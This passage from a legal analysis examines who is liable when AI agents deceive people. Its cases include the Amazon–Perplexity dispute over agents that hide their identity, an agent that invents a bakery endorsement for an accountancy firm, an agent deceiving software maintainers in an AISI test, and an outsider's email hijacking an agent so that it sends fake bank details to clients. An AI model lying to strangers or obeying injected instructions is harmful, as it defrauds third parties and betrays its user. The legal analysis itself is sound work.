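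The Ninth Circuit's decision did not establish that agents may hide. It left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the result might differ for an agent whose company contacts the website from its own servers. It also cites the case of hiQ, which had won a ruling under the same anti-hacking statute but later lost to LinkedIn on contract grounds, partly over fake profiles, and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

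Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August (Yona, 2026). A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

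That is the latest ruling, but the case continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, which it says doesn't identify itself either. Contract law is more promising for Amazon than it would be for Ben, because Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions, whereas people who receive an email usually have no agreement with the sender.

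### A user orders a fake bank notice

If a fraudster tells an agent to write to 10,000 people in a bank's name and collect their passwords, he is legally the sender, as he would be if he had used ordinary mailing software. A prosecutor has to prove that the fraudster meant to defraud, and his instructions to the agent may be the best evidence.

He also breaks the FTC's rule by posing as the bank. The identity fraud statute protects details that identify individuals, so whether it applies can depend on whether he signs with a real employee's name.

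The company running the agent is much harder to hold legally responsible than the fraudster using it. To be an accomplice, the company would have to know about the fraud and mean to help. Civil claims face a similar obstacle. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used services that were open to everyone. A company that learned of the fraudster and deliberately kept serving him would have a weaker defense. The model's developer, if it is a different firm, is further removed from the fraud and may never have seen the request.

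In 2024 the FTC tried to hold a toolmaker responsible when it accused Rytr, a writing service that could generate detailed fake reviews, of giving customers the means to deceive. In December 2025 it set aside its order against the company, which makes a similar case against the maker of a general-purpose agent less likely, at least at the federal level.

### An agent with a lawful goal lies to strangers

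Suppose Anna tells her agent to find new clients for her accountancy firm. It emails 500 strangers and falsely claims that a well-known bakery chain has endorsed her, much as AI Village's agents invented endorsements for their benefits tool. Anna didn't ask the agent to lie and doesn't know that it did.

Responsibility for the unsolicited email is easier to assign. The email advertises Anna's firm, and the firm started the agent, so the firm is probably the sender under CAN-SPAM and has to offer a way to opt out. If the strangers who received it are individuals in the EU, the firm also needed their consent. Both rules apply whether or not Anna meant to deceive anybody.

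Fraud requires a guilty mind, and fraud law has always dealt with lies written by humans. No human wrote the lie in this email, and the elements of the offence are spread across different parties. Anna wanted business, which is lawful, and didn't know the claim was false. The company running the agent didn't know about the email. The developer knew only that its models sometimes make things up. The agent produced the lie, but the law doesn't treat it as a person whose intent could count. A court can't simply combine Anna's wish for clients with the agent's false sentence to make one guilty mind.

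If Anna finds out and lets the agent carry on, she now has the knowledge that was missing. If she deliberately avoids its sent folder because she suspects what is there, American courts can treat that as knowledge too. English courts have accepted since *Derry v. Peek* (1889) that recklessness about the truth is enough in a civil claim for deceit. But an owner who trusts an agent that has always behaved well is at most careless.

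Since January 2026, a defendant in a California civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah's consumer protection statutes don't allow the defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement. Under both laws, whoever brings the claim must still prove the rest of it, including intent where a statute requires it.

The FTC is the authority most likely to pursue Anna's firm, because it can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. But its AI cases have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do, and Genasci Smith and colleagues think it remains unclear how the FTC will treat agents. Strangers who lost money could sue for negligence, but courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss unless the parties already had some relationship, so existing customers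 would have a better chance. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Even less of this law applies if the agent lies without selling anything or taking money. During the British test in July, nobody at AISI intended the agent to deceive the two software maintainers, and the agent wasn't advertising a product. The maintainers might have had a claim if the malicious code had damaged their computers, but it is hard to name a rule that anyone broke when the agent deceived them and wasted hours of their time.

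### An outsider takes over Anna's agent

In the third case, an outsider's email hijacks Anna's agent, which then sends new bank details to her clients. The outsider is guilty of fraud because he intended it, even though every message came from Anna's real account. He may also have broken the anti-hacking statute. If a user accesses a website through an agent, then an outsider who steers the agent into Anna's mailbox would seem to access her account. But the Ninth Circuit expressly limited its decision to the facts before it, and this argument goes well beyond them.

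Anna didn't intend to deceive anyone, so she isn't guilty of fraud, but she may still bear some of the loss. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker broke into a car dealer's email and told a buyer to wire more than $700,000 to the wrong account. A US appeals court sent the case back for trial to decide which business had been in the better position to prevent the fraud. A court that took this approach with Anna and her clients might ask whether she had switched off the approval step and whether they rang her before paying.

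European clients can also rely on data protection law. Anna's firm must take reasonable security measures and normally report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours. The company running the agent often has its own security duties because it processes the mailbox on her behalf.

That company could also be negligent if it left out protection that comparable products have. Its contract with Anna may limit what she can recover, but her clients never signed it. To hold the model's developer liable, the clients would have to show that the model was unreasonably easy to hijack and that a better one would have ignored the email. One successful attack is weak evidence, because every known model sometimes fails.

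### Proposals for closing the gap

Strict liability would make someone pay for the harm even if they hadn't been careless. If it fell on users, they would be liable for their agents roughly as employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job. Users benefit from the agent and decide how much freedom it has. However, they can't inspect or retrain the model, and the messages it sends in one night could bankrupt them. Some users could buy insurance, but a householder who only used an agent to find a plumber probably wouldn't.

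Strict liability for developers or the companies that run agents would fall on parties who can improve the product and spread the cost across millions of customers. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create product liability claims against AI developers. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will treat software as a product whose maker is liable even when not at fault. They cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not money sent to a fraudster. Extending such rules to fraud would make developers pay for losses caused by text that is often indistinguishable from honest business email. They might respond by refusing many honest requests or reading far more of their customers' mail. A small developer that gives its model away can't monitor how people use it.

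Under negligence rules, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < chance of the harm × size of the harm

In the earlier example of a hijacked agent, a daily sending limit cut the expected loss to Anna's clients from £28,800 to £2,880. If such a hijacking has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the limit prevents an expected loss of about £259 a year. Leaving out the limit would be negligent if its expense and inconvenience together came to less than that. These figures are invented, and courts would have trouble finding better ones because nobody knows how often agents are hijacked. Victims would also need records that only the company holds. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have eased the burden of proof in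 some AI cases, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty, which would require the companies that develop and run agents to put the user's interests first. This would deal with an agent that steers its user towards its maker's partners. It would not protect third parties, and could make things worse for them, since an agent that overpraises Anna's firm to 500 strangers is serving her interests.

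A duty to supervise would fit the second case better. The law could require a business to approve its agent's first message to any stranger, keep a record of what the agent read and sent, and stop the agent when complaints arrive. A breach would be easy to identify without asking what any person or agent intended. But people might still approve messages out of habit, and the duty would burden a two-person firm more than a large one. Both problems would be smaller if the duty covered only first messages to strangers and changes to payment details, and if the company running the agent had to build in those checks.
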